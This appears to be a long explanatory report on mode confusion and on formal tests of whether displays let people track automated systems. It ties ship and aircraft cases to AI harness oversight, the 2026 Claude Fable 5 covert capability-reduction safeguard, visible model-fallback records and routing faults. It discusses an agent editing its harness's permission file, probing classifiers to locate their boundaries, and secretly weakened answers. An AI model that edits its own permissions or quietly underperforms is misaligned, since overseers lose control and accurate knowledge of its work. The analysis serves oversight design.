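Petroleumstilsynet found no breaches of the regulations but asked for improvement on two points, the crew's failure to follow the alarm guidelines and the handling of the hose. It named the lack of thrust and the choice to work on the upwind side as the direct causes. Equinor considered that choice consistent with industry guidance, which allows it after an overall assessment of the cargo work. But on the downwind side, the same lack of thrust would have let the ship drift away from the platform, whether or not the crew understood their alarms.

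### Testing the systems together

The regulator made no finding of its own about testing the ship's systems in combination, but Equinor saw such testing as a central problem. Two of its three packages of measures concerned DP system integration, which means making equipment from different suppliers work together. Såtendal called for a stronger role for the integrator when a ship enters service, better failure modes and effects analysis, and clearer alarm messages. Skansi Offshore repaired the DP, thruster and blackout safety systems and repeated the failure tests before the ship returned to work.

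Many of the recommendations made after the collision matched earlier ones from a project that Equinor had started in autumn 2018 to review past losses of position. Equinor planned to start putting the project's recommendations into practice in autumn 2019.

A useful test during trials would have been to disconnect the frequency measurement with the DP system running and the ship well away from anything it could hit, and watch both the thrusters and the screens. As on the Royal Majesty, testing each device separately could easily miss the problem. Engineers can similarly test AI agents by making one of their inputs fail.

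Other ships have since had similar problems. *DP Event Bulletin 01-24* (2024), from IMCA, a trade association for marine contractors, describes a vessel whose power management system was set to share the load among three generators when only two were connected in parallel. The resulting imbalance lowered the electrical frequency until a protective function limited every thruster. The vessel lost position and had to make an emergency disconnection from its work. IMCA's later *DP Event Bulletin 03-24* (2024) states that trials of the overall power and propulsion systems must include blackout protection and thrust limitation.

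The alarms were harder to fix than the hardware. A year after the collision, Petroleumstilsynet's *Tilsynet med oppfølging av granskinger etter kollisjon mellom Sjoborg og Statfjord A* (2020) followed up on the promised measures. Equinor's investigation had treated the alarms and their descriptions as an underlying cause and a failed safeguard. The ship's owner reported that it had dealt with them, and Equinor closed the matter on that basis. Neither Equinor nor an outside party had checked whether the alarms had become less frequent or whether crews could now understand them.

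## A formal test of whether a display shows enough

Engineers can partly check whether a crew will understand a machine's alarms and displays before anyone uses it, by comparing the machine's possible behavior with what a person can work out from its display. Asaf Degani, the driver in the cruise control case, and the control theorist Michael Heymann published a method for this in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002). The analyst looks for sequences of events that would leave a person wrong about the machine even if they had learned what the manual teaches and read the display correctly.

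### The parts of the test

The analyst begins by writing down four things:

- **The machine** is a list of states, a list of events, and a rule for what each event does. If event e happens in state s, the machine moves to next(s, e). Some events are actions by the user, and others, such as a lost signal, happen by themselves.
- **The task** divides the states into classes that the user must tell apart, and class(s) is the class of state s. Two states can share a class if the user should do the same thing in both.
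- **The display** is a function, show(s), which gives what the user sees when the machine is in state s.
- **The user's model** has its own states and its own rule for moving between them. The believed state, u, changes only when the user perceives something, such as their own action, a sound, or a change in what the display shows.

The analyst, or a program, then runs the machine and the user's model side by side:

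1. Start with the pair made up of the machine's initial state and the user's initial belief.
2. For every event that can happen in that state, work out the machine's next state and the user's next belief.
3. Flag the new pair if the actual and believed states belong to different classes, or if the user is wrong about which changes can happen next.
4. Repeat from step 2 for every pair that has not come up before, and stop when there are no new ones.

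The search always ends, because a machine with 8 states and a user's model with 5 can form at most 40 pairs. It also covers event sequences of any length, since longer sequences can only revisit the same pairs. A simulator trial covers only the sequences its designers chose to test.

Degani and Heymann distinguish three faults. In an error state, the machine is in one class and the user believes it is in another. Degani was in an error state on the highway when he believed his cruise control was off, but it was overridden and still set at 40. In a blocking state, the machine can make a change that the user's model does not include. The Aratere's crew could have forced a transfer of control by holding the button for five seconds, but their model of the steering system did not include this. In an augmenting state, the user expects a change that the machine will not make. The same crew expected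 a short press to give them the wheel, but it would not do so while the rudder commands were 9° apart.

The result depends on how much the analyst assumes the user remembers. A driver who always remembers pressing "set" can work out that the cruise control is only overridden, so the car passes the test. If the driver relies on the switches alone, the car fails, because the switches look the same whether the control is overridden or has no speed set. For that driver, the display shows enough only if any two states that look alike also belong to the same class, so whenever show(s) = show(t), class(s) must equal class(t).

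### The Royal Majesty as a machine with two position sources

Degani's *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty* does not write out a state machine for the ship, but a minimal one needs only two states. The reported position comes from satellites in the first and from dead reckoning in the second. Losing the satellite signal moves the machine from the first state to the second, and regaining the signal moves it back. The two states belong to different classes because officers should check a dead-reckoned position against another source.

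Suppose the officers begin with the right belief and change it only when a display changes.

| Event | Actual source | Belief from the main console alone | Belief if the receiver's screen counts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Satellites | Satellites | Satellites |
| Signal lost | Dead reckoning | Satellites (error state) | Dead reckoning |
| Signal regained | Satellites | Satellites | Satellites |

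The main console alone fails the test at the first event. The console looked the same in both states, so knowing more about the receiver would not have let an officer tell them apart. Training could have helped only by teaching officers never to treat the console's position as confirmed. The display passes if it includes the receiver's small screen, which showed the letters SOL and DR whenever the receiver was using dead reckoning.

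The ship had the display that passes the test when it ran aground. A pass means that the information exists somewhere in what the analyst chose to count, and the officers could have walked to the chart table at any time to see it. The Manawanui would also pass, because a screen on its bridge showed that the autopilot was on.

The result therefore depends on what is counted, and a sensible rule is to count only what people can see from where they do the task. The NTSB took much the same view of the Royal Majesty. It concluded, in findings reprinted by Husemann and colleagues, that the console, or repeaters visible from it, should have shown the status of critical equipment. The ship fails under that rule, and the repair is to move or copy the indication. Even then, experiments would be needed to establish whether a busy officer would read it.

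Sounds need similar care. If the receiver's one-second chirp counts as something the officers perceive, the console passes the test when the signal is first lost, provided they remember the chirp for the next 33 hours. If the receiver made no sound when the signal returned, they would wrongly believe that it was still using dead reckoning. The console would fail the test for this mistake too, even though the mistake would only have led to some unnecessary checking. An analyst has to judge separately which error states are dangerous.

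The test also works for links between machines. On the Royal Majesty, the autopilot can be treated as the user and the receiver's messages as the display. The messages pass the test if the autopilot reads their status field and fail if it ignores that field. This ship's autopilot ignored it, so it was in the same error state as the officers at the console.

### Rushby's altitude example

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, developed a closely related method. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (2002), he used Murφ, a program that explores every state a system can reach. His example came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators.

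One crew was climbing to 5,000 feet. The captain had armed altitude capture, which should stop the climb at the chosen height. As the aircraft neared that height, the autopilot switched by itself to a levelling-off mode, and this disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which took the autopilot out of the levelling-off mode and left nothing to stop the climb. The captain said "Oops, it didn't arm" as the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, and it levelled off at about 5,500.

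Rushby described the autopilot with two variables: which of four modes was controlling the climb, and whether capture was armed. He gave the pilot a simpler model, in which capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the chosen height or the pilot turns capture off. He required the two models to agree on whether the aircraft was going to stop at the chosen height. Murφ found the failure in 0.24 seconds. It occurs after three events: the pilot arms capture, the aircraft comes near the height, and the pilot selects a rate of climb.

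Repairing the original fault revealed others. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, and Everett Palmer, who had reported the incident, had already found the original fault by examining a formal specification by hand. They proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached its target height, but warned that this might conflict with other goals of the design. When Rushby made the equivalent change, Murφ found that pressing "altitude hold" on the way up would now cancel the capture without the pilot expecting it. He corrected that, and Murφ found another mismatch, in which pressing the capture button a second time while the aircraft was levelling off disarmed the capture but did not stop the levelling off. The original design had a different form of this fault, which the first search had not reported. A further change removed the fault. The final search covered seven states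 and took 0.23 seconds. A designer can easily rerun such a fast check after every change, including small ones that seem unlikely to matter.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that could reverse the pilot's belief at any time. The design then failed in many ways. He added a light that was on whenever capture was armed, had the pilot read it before every action, and required the pilot's belief to be right only immediately after an action. With those changes, the design passed.

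Checking beliefs only after actions suits a pilot who is about to press a button, but it is too lenient for a supervisor whose mistake is to do nothing. The officers of the Royal Majesty could have held a false belief for hours between actions without failing the test. For supervisors, the analyst should also check beliefs after every change the machine makes by itself. A forgetful supervisor will pass this stricter version only by looking at the display often enough, and the model does not include how often people look. Rushby acknowledges that his approach does not address excessive demands on an operator's attention.

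The method also does not account for how long actions take. In its model, the pilot always has time to read the display before each action. The captain had a tenth of a second between the automatic mode change and his next action, which is less time than people need to react to a light.

Rushby also suggested using his method to check the mental model that suits one aircraft against another aircraft, to find out what pilots who switch between them need to learn. Interislander could have run a similar check when it replaced the Aratere's steering system. In the crew's mental model, pressing the button always moved control to the wheel, but the new system did this only if the commands agreed to within 2°. The check would have revealed the mismatch at the first press with the wheel and rudder apart.

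He also suggested measuring the load on the operator by the size of the simplest model that can keep track of the machine. The basic test needs a limit on this load because a display of every internal variable passes easily, even though operators can have more information than they can use, as the Sjoborg's crew did with its alarms.

### Leveson's list of error-prone features

Leveson and her colleagues started from design features that tend to confuse people. *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, by Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, lists six categories of these features from the group's earlier work. All six appear in the cases described so far.

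| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | An airliner's descent rate and descent angle looked almost alike on the same display |
| Inconsistent behaviour | The Manawanui's levers turned the thrusters in hand steering but not on autopilot |
| Indirect mode change | The Royal Majesty's receiver switched to dead reckoning by itself |
| Lack of appropriate feedback | None of the Sjoborg's recorded alarms mentioned the limit on its thrusters |
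| Operator authority limits | The Aratere's steering system refused the crew's attempts to take over |
| Unintended side effects | Transferring thrust control on the John S. McCain unlinked the throttles |

A reviewer can use the list before anyone has written down a user's model, and can find features that deserve attention even if the display announces them properly. But a feature on the list is only a possible problem. For example, every automatic fallback is an indirect mode change, and ships and aircraft need fallbacks. The group concluded from the altitude example that, to identify such errors, the analyst needed a simple model of the user's view as well as a specification of the software.

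Rodriguez and colleagues tried this combination on the descent phase of a flight management system. They based the system on the MD-11 airliner's but invented many of the details, so their findings do not apply to the real aircraft. In their design, if an aircraft was going too fast as it neared an altitude with a speed limit, it would automatically stop descending until it had slowed down. The pilot saw a message that the speed limit had been exceeded, but the panel that announces modes did not change. The researchers suggested adding "Stop Descent" and "Begin Descent" messages. They also found that the pilot's guide and the specification gave different conditions for the change from cruise to early descent, so a pilot who had learned the guide perfectly could still have been wrong.

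Rodriguez (2000), a master's thesis that has the same title and was supervised by Leveson, describes another kind of mode, the supervisory mode, which records who is currently giving the controller its instructions. The machine's states should include this, because a model of the John S. McCain's steering that left out which station had control could not have represented the helmsman's mistake.

Software can also search for features on the list. Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003), in *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, looked for every way a system could enter a default mode that pilots never select directly. Experts on the specification had listed 19. The software could not prove that these were the only ones, and the failed proofs led the team to two more. The experts had missed these two, although none of the 21 was surprising in retrospect.

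### Size, and states that nobody listed

Each independent setting multiplies the number of states. Twenty on/off settings produce about a million combinations, even before the analyst pairs them with the user's beliefs. Rushby reported that programs like Murφ routinely handled tens of millions of states, but his own examples had no more than 14. Joshi and colleagues also used a theorem prover, which takes more skill to use. It derives results by rules of logic, so the number of states does not limit it.

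Analysts mostly keep the model small by leaving out detail. Rushby's model recorded whether the aircraft was near its chosen height, but not the height itself. It also allowed impossible sequences, such as arriving at a height before coming near it. This is safe for faults of this kind, because a design that passes with the extra sequences will also pass without them. The simplification does cause some false alarms, which the analyst removes by adding detail.

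Leaving out a real state or event is much more dangerous. The designers of the Royal Majesty's autopilot did not expect a satellite receiver to fall back to dead reckoning. A formal test based on their understanding of the receiver would have omitted that state and passed. Because the test covers only the states someone has listed, engineers still need to disconnect real inputs and watch what happens.

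The written specification may also allow more than one behaviour. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, examined a specification for a system that drivers use and found 23 transitions where it did not settle what the system should do. They traced these to three ambiguities, which mean that two manufacturers could follow the specification and build cars that behave differently. In a separate count, 52 transitions broke at least one of their rules about what the interface should convey.

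Leveson's group has since worked on a method that doesn't need a complete list of states. Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023), in *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, adapt a technique in which analysts consider how a control action could lead to a loss. The method suits systems that are hard to reduce to a state machine, but the analysts can't be certain they have thought of everything.

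### What analysts can check in an AI agent

These studies concern aircraft and vehicles, so applying the test to AI agents is an extrapolation. It seems reasonable for the harness, which is ordinary software with discrete settings. Suppose a harness has three permission levels (read only, edit with approval, and edit freely) and can run either the selected model or a fallback, which makes six states. The screen shows the permission level and the name of the model the overseer selected.

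The display fails the test as soon as the router switches to the fallback, because the screen still shows the selected model's name. If the harness prints a message about the switch and the message then scrolls out of view, the display passes for an overseer with a perfect memory but fails for a forgetful one. If the screen showed the name of the running model for as long as it ran, the display would pass for both, provided they looked at it. Rushby meant this when he wrote that displays should let operators "reload" their mental state.

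The model inside the harness has no comparable list of states, but the analyst does not have to predict its behaviour. The analyst can assume that the model may request any tool at any time, just as Rushby allowed events in any order, and check that the harness and the display respond correctly to every request. If they do, the overseer can tell from the display what the agent is able to do, whatever the model produces. The test does not show which permitted action the agent will choose or whether its work will be good. It also cannot check the model's stated confidence, because the harness has no record of the right answer.

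Broad tools weaken even the first of these results. An agent that can run any command may be able to edit the file in which the harness stores its permissions, so the analyst has to either include that edit as an event or prevent it. A general-purpose command line offers so many ways to make such changes that nobody could be confident of listing them all. A short list of narrow tools is much easier to check.

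The harness may also lack some of the facts. A company that runs a model as an online service can switch models on its own computers, and its reply may carry the same model name either way. The Royal Majesty's main console had the same problem, since it received the same kind of position data whatever the source. No redesign of the overseer's screen would pass the test until the company reported which model had answered.

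## Claude Fable 5, 2026: hidden and announced reductions in an AI model's ability

When Anthropic released its AI model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it told users about some reductions in the model's ability but hid others. If a request concerned cybersecurity or biology, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user saw a notice. Fable 5 itself answered requests about developing frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, but with deliberately limited effectiveness and no notice. AI researchers protested, and within about two days Anthropic had apologised and replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible one.

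### What each safeguard did

Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), presents two versions of one new model. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 was for general use and had additional classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse and can stop the main model from responding. These classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one). Opus 4.8 answered the requests they flagged.

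Anthropic promised in the post that "users will be informed whenever this occurs" and estimated that it would happen in less than 5% of sessions. It acknowledged that the classifiers would also catch harmless requests. Most requests about biology and chemistry would go to Opus 4.8 for the time being, because Anthropic had prioritized an early release over precise safeguards.

The post did not mention the safeguard on frontier AI development. Anthropic disclosed it only in the system card, a 319-page document about the model's tests and safeguards, and has since replaced the passage. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison preserved the original wording: Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes it at length. The safeguard applied to work such as designing chips for machine learning or building the systems that train large models. No other model would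 take over. Instead, Anthropic would limit Fable 5's effectiveness by methods such as these:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors are sets of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it works, which push its output in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour by training a small number of weights and leaving the rest alone.

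Elsewhere in the passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic wrote that it expected little effect on anything except frontier AI development and that Claude would "still respond helpfully". The quoted passage does not specify how much weaker the answers would be.

| | Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation | Frontier AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered a flagged request | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5, with limited effectiveness |
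| What the user was meant to see | A notice of the switch | Nothing |
| Where Anthropic disclosed it | Launch post and system card | System card only |
| Anthropic's estimate | Less than 5% of sessions | About 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations |

The 0.03% is an average over all of Anthropic's customers, so the share would have been higher among the organisations affected. If they made up 0.1% of customers and each had average traffic, the safeguard would have affected about 30% of their traffic. They probably used the model more than average, which would lower the share. At ten times the average traffic, it would be 3%. The hidden safeguard could therefore have regularly affected a few AI developers' work with the model.

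### Whether the switch to Opus 4.8 was always announced

Some reports described the launch differently. *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), by the software vendor Hyrax, claimed that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had switched flagged requests to Opus 4.8 without notifying the user. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune, 2026) described the hidden safeguard as a switch to a less capable model. The original system card contradicts the Fortune account, stating that Fable 5 would not fall back to a different model for frontier AI development.

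Anthropic's documents also contradict Hyrax. The launch post promised a notice without excepting any product. The help page that Constellation Research quoted in June lists Claude Code among the products in which users see a notice and a label on the answer. The revised version of the card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), divides the products into three groups:

- The web, desktop and mobile apps switch automatically and tell the user which model handled the request.
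- The API, through which developers connect their own software to Claude, blocks the request and returns a reason, unless the developer has set up a fallback.
- Some other Claude interfaces, which the card does not name, always switch automatically and produce a "session event".

A session event is a record for software, so a person learns about the switch only if the software displays it. The API had a similar gap. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a developer guide that Anthropic published on launch day, describes one kind of retry as invisible. If a developer had turned on automatic fallback and the classifier blocked a streamed answer before its first word, no event in the stream marked the switch, although the usage record at the end did. An outside company's product could therefore have switched models without its users knowing.

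Anthropic's policy was probably to announce these switches in its own products from the start. Its documents don't rule out a display fault in some version of Claude Code, but Hyrax gives no evidence of one.

### Anthropic's reasons for hiding a safeguard

Anthropic's reasons for restricting this work were different from its reasons for concealing the restriction. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. In the system card, it also said it was concerned about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without matching safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. It later told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it wanted to protect an American and allied lead in advanced chips and the software that runs on them.

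*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explains why it hid the safeguard. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to achieve. It could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false positives (harmless requests that a classifier flags by mistake).

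The argument is that someone testing the safeguard can learn from each notice that an attempt has failed, and can use many such results to work out roughly where the classifier draws the line. A company that expects this has to set the line well beyond the requests that worry it, so the classifier also catches harmless ones. If nobody can see when the safeguard acts, the company can set the line closer to the requests it wants to catch. The biology classifier shows how broad a visible safeguard built in a hurry may have to be. An equally broad one for AI development would probably have caught a lot of ordinary machine learning work.

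This is a good argument about timing, but it does not show that safeguards have to be hidden to work. Anthropic used visible ones for cybersecurity and biology, where a successful attack could arguably do more harm. According to the launch post, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had made some progress towards one. Visible safeguards could therefore be fairly robust, and the main benefit of concealment was an earlier release with fewer interruptions for users.

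### The critics' case

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected reactions from AI researchers and policy experts, some of whom objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more unequal. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, thought that concentrating these abilities would slow science, including AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Telling users about the restriction does not resolve either objection, and Willison wrote after the reversal that he would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

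Others objected to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said it was appalling to lose access to the best models in an "under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the claim that AI companies exaggerate safety risks to justify monopolies.

Users could not tell a limited answer from the model's best effort. Suppose a researcher asks Fable 5 why a training run is slow, and none of its suggestions help. The safeguard may have weakened them, the service may have an accidental fault, or the problem may be too hard for the model. The researcher should try another model in the first case, report a fault in the second and rethink the approach in the third, but cannot tell which case applies. Anyone whose work resembled frontier AI development had reason for this doubt, and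 most of them would never have triggered the safeguard, so the low share of affected traffic understates the harm.

Concealment also made the claim of "very few false positives" hard to check. People who see a notice on a harmless request can complain, and Anthropic can use the complaints to correct the classifier. Users were best placed to find the hidden safeguard's mistakes, but they did not know when it had acted.

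The size of the hidden reduction was also unknown, because no published score covered Fable 5 under the hidden interventions. For the visible classifiers, Anthropic reported in the system card that Fable 5 scores about as well as Opus 4.8 where they trigger and about as well as Mythos 5 elsewhere, so a user who sees the notice can look up how good the substitute is.

Even visible switches between models complicate testing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports an independent test in which Fable 5 passed 22.0% of all tasks, but only 17.6% of those on which its safeguards diverted answers to Opus 4.8. The article concludes that the safeguards made it impossible to measure Fable 5's abilities directly. That is true of the diverted tasks, but testers who know which model answered can at least report those tasks separately, which they could not do if the safeguard were hidden.

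Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had legitimate reasons, whether safety, competition or both, not to want others to develop frontier models with Fable 5, and that the serious mistake was weakening answers without telling the user. The evidence fits his view well. Disclosing the policy in the system card was better than not disclosing it, but readers learned only that some answers would be weaker, not which ones.

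### The reversal

Anthropic announced the change on 10 June, the day after the launch. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." If the classifiers flagged a request about frontier AI development, it would now visibly go to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. The spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers.

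On 11 June Anthropic revised the system card and recorded the change in a changelog at the front. The visible version was little used at first, because on 12 June Anthropic suspended access to both models after the US government issued an export control directive. Anthropic later restored access to Fable 5.

### What a user sees now

The current design is in a help page, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, and works as follows:

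1. Classifiers check each request together with everything else the model reads, including its memory, files, search results and content from connected services.
2. If they flag something, Claude runs the request again on an Opus model in the same conversation.
3. A notice explains that the model has switched.
4. A label on the answer gives the model that produced it.
5. The model picker, the menu in which the user chose Fable 5, moves to Opus and stays there for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it.

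Users can turn off automatic switching. If they do, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they decide whether to send the same message to a weaker model.

The notice, the label and the picker help the user at different times. The notice appears when the switch happens, but the user may miss it, as the Royal Majesty's officers missed the receiver's chirp. The label stays with the answer, so someone who reads it a week later can still see which model produced it. The picker shows which model will handle the next request, so the display passes Degani and Heymann's test even if the user has forgotten the switch, as long as they look at the picker.

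Because the conversation stays on Opus, one false positive early in a long conversation leaves the user with the weaker model until they change it back, even if nothing later would trigger the classifiers. But an automatic return to Fable 5 would add a second change for the user to track. IMO's rule on resuming automatic functions after a manual override is similar.

The first step is a particular problem for agents. A person who types a question about viruses may guess why the model switched. But an agent might open a file or web page that its overseer has never seen, and if the classifier flags it, the overseer sees a switch with no obvious connection to the task. A notice that named the subject and the item that triggered the switch would help the overseer find a mistake, but it would also reveal more to anyone probing the classifier. Anthropic no longer uses the argument about probing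 to justify giving no notice, but the argument still matters for how much a notice should contain.

Pausing suits work where the choice of model matters, such as a test of Fable 5 or a difficult piece of code. It is less convenient for an agent left running overnight, because one flagged file could stop the job until morning. Switching models and clearly recording the switch may be better for that agent, if the overseer checks the record before relying on the results.

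### What a developer's software receives

Developers who use the API have to build much of this themselves. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the main documentation page, explains that a refused request returns a successful response (status code 200) with the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category such as "cyber", "bio" or "frontier_llm". Monitoring software that only counts errors will miss refusals, much as the Royal Majesty's autopilot missed the receiver's "invalid" status.

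The API does not switch models by default. If a developer turns on its automatic fallback, the response contains three records of what happened:

- The "model" field at the top level names the model that produced the answer.
- A "fallback" block marks the point where one model took over from another.
- A list called "usage.iterations" records every attempt, including the ones that a classifier stopped.

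The top-level "model" field is the one to show an overseer who only wants to know which model answered, but software can read it too early. If a classifier stops Fable 5 partway through a streamed answer, the opening message already lists Fable 5 as the model, and the correct name appears only in the fallback block and the final usage record. Bricken and colleagues therefore recommend "usage.iterations" as the reliable check on whether a fallback model served a turn.

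The fallback block is also missing from many later answers. For about an hour after a conversation falls back, the API sends further requests straight to the weaker model. No classifier declines those requests, so there is no transfer to mark. A program that watched only for fallback blocks would report the first switch but not that the weaker model was still answering. This routing is not guaranteed, so any later request may go to Fable 5 first. The display therefore has to take the model's name from each response, not from the last announced change.

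The records have improved since the launch. In the mid-June version of the page, Anthropic described a fallback block that named only the two models. By November, the block also named the category that had caused the switch. The Sjoborg's alarms did not link effects to causes in this way.

### Several agents in one session

A single label is not enough when several agents work together. Bricken and colleagues explain that when a classifier refuses one agent's request, only that agent moves to the fallback model and the others stay on Fable 5. This also applies to subagents in Claude Code, which the main agent starts for parts of a task.

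Suppose a main agent divides the review of a large program among five subagents, and the classifier flags only the one examining the login code. Opus 4.8, the weaker model, finishes that part, and the main agent, still on Fable 5, combines the five reports. The main agent's label would correctly show Fable 5, even though Opus 4.8 had reviewed the part where a missed fault could matter most. The overseer needs to know which agent switched models and which part of the result depends on that agent's work.

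A developer can also leave a subagent without a fallback, because the API's fallback setting applies to a single request and does not carry over to calls that an agent's tools make to other models. A subagent without its own setting gets a refusal, and the main agent might then write its report without the subagent's part. Anthropic advises developers to log every refusal and every answer from a fallback model, and to set an alert for any difference between the two counts.

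A refusal can also stop the agent. In Managed Agents, one of Anthropic's products for developers, a refused turn ends and the session goes idle, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. While idle, the agent produces no work that could be mistaken for Fable 5's, but an overseer who does not check on it may lose hours.

AISI's testing software, Inspect, shows that a full record of model switches is practical. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, it records which model was requested and which one answered for each response, and counts the switches across a test, including those in subagents. The viewer marks each affected response with a badge and shows a summary at the top, so a tester can see that a switch happened before looking for where. Without a fallback, a refused task usually scores zero, which looks the same as a failure of ability, so Inspect can treat refusals as errors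 instead.

### The rules in autumn 2026

By autumn, Anthropic had extended visible switching to other models. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* covers Opus 5 and 5.5 and describes all fallbacks as transparent, meaning the user sees a notice and a label. The Claude Code documentation also lists automatic fallback for Fable models in general, which would include the newer Fable 5.2. The table shows which model takes over when a classifier flags a request.

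| Selected model | Offensive cybersecurity | Higher-risk biology | Frontier AI development | Extracting the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model | An Opus model in the apps; no recommended fallback through the API |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | None; the request is blocked |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback | None; the request is blocked |

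A label now has to include the version number to be useful. Someone who selects Opus 5.5 may get an answer from Opus 5 or Opus 4.8, and a label with only the word "Opus" would not show the change.

Switches have also become harder to predict from the request. Anthropic is refining the classifiers for Opus 5 and 5.5 partly by using signals of how much it trusts an account, so two people might send the same request and get answers from different models. An overseer who has learned the rule therefore still needs to check the label.

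The extra false positives that Anthropic warned about in June seem to have been manageable. Anthropic has since updated its biology safeguards to reduce false positives substantially, according to its page for *Claude Fable 5.2*. It also now charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, which were free in June. The charges apply to categories in which it measured few false positives as of September, including frontier AI development. Anthropic has not published the false-positive rates, and a narrow category can produce few false positives because few requests come near it. Still, three months after the reversal, Anthropic considered the visible safeguard accurate enough to charge people for triggering it.

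## Routing and settings faults in AI services, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic weakened some of Fable 5's answers on purpose, but AI services have also given weaker answers because of faults. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its model router broke. In the same month, three bugs lowered the quality of Anthropic's Claude models, and in spring 2026 three changes to Claude Code had a similar effect. The services kept answering throughout. In both of Anthropic's cases, users complained before the company found a cause.

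### GPT-5's router

GPT-5 was several models under one name. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that picked between them. The router chose based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". After a user reached a usage limit, a smaller version of each model took over. GPT-5 replaced five older models as the default in ChatGPT. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had called the old menu of models a "very confusing mess". However, the menu had shown people which model they were using.

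GPT-5 launched on 7 August. In a post the next day, reproduced by Willison (2025), Altman wrote that the "autoswitcher" had been down for "a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. He did not say where the requests had gone. The fast model probably answered hard questions that should have gone to the reasoning model.

If so, the fault was in the routing, and both models were working normally and would have passed any test run on them directly. A user might have noticed that a hard question got a surprisingly quick answer, but GPT-5 was so new that users did not yet know how long it usually took. Paid users who selected the reasoning model themselves presumably avoided the problem.

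Altman did not say whether OpenAI's monitoring or its users found the fault first. The router fault does not explain all the disappointment with GPT-5. One critic quoted in Fortune thought the core problem was that the model did not feel like a major advance. As with Fable 5's hidden safeguard, users could not tell what had caused a poor answer.

Altman promised to adjust how the router chose models, make the reasoning model easier to select, and make it clearer which model was answering. BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* (2025) reports that by 13 August users could choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking". Users who pick "Fast" or "Thinking" know what kind of answer to expect, but those who pick "Auto", which Altman expected most users to want, still need a label on each answer because the router chooses for them. In December OpenAI stopped automatically switching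 users on its free and low-cost Go plans to a reasoning model, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. These users could more easily tell which model they had, but they lost the automatic help with hard questions.

### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces a month of complaints to three overlapping bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models, not in the trained models or any setting users controlled.

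| Bug | Active | Models | What users could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September, with some later rollouts | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September | Sonnet 4; Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English text, or obvious errors in code |
| Most likely next word dropped | Late August to 4 September (Haiku 3.5) or 12 September (Opus 3) | Haiku 3.5; probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests | Worse answers, but not every time |

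The first bug sent ordinary requests to servers configured for a forthcoming context window of a million tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic does not explain why this made the answers worse. The bug affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load across servers misrouted many more. The share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Anthropic gave no comparable figures for the other two bugs.

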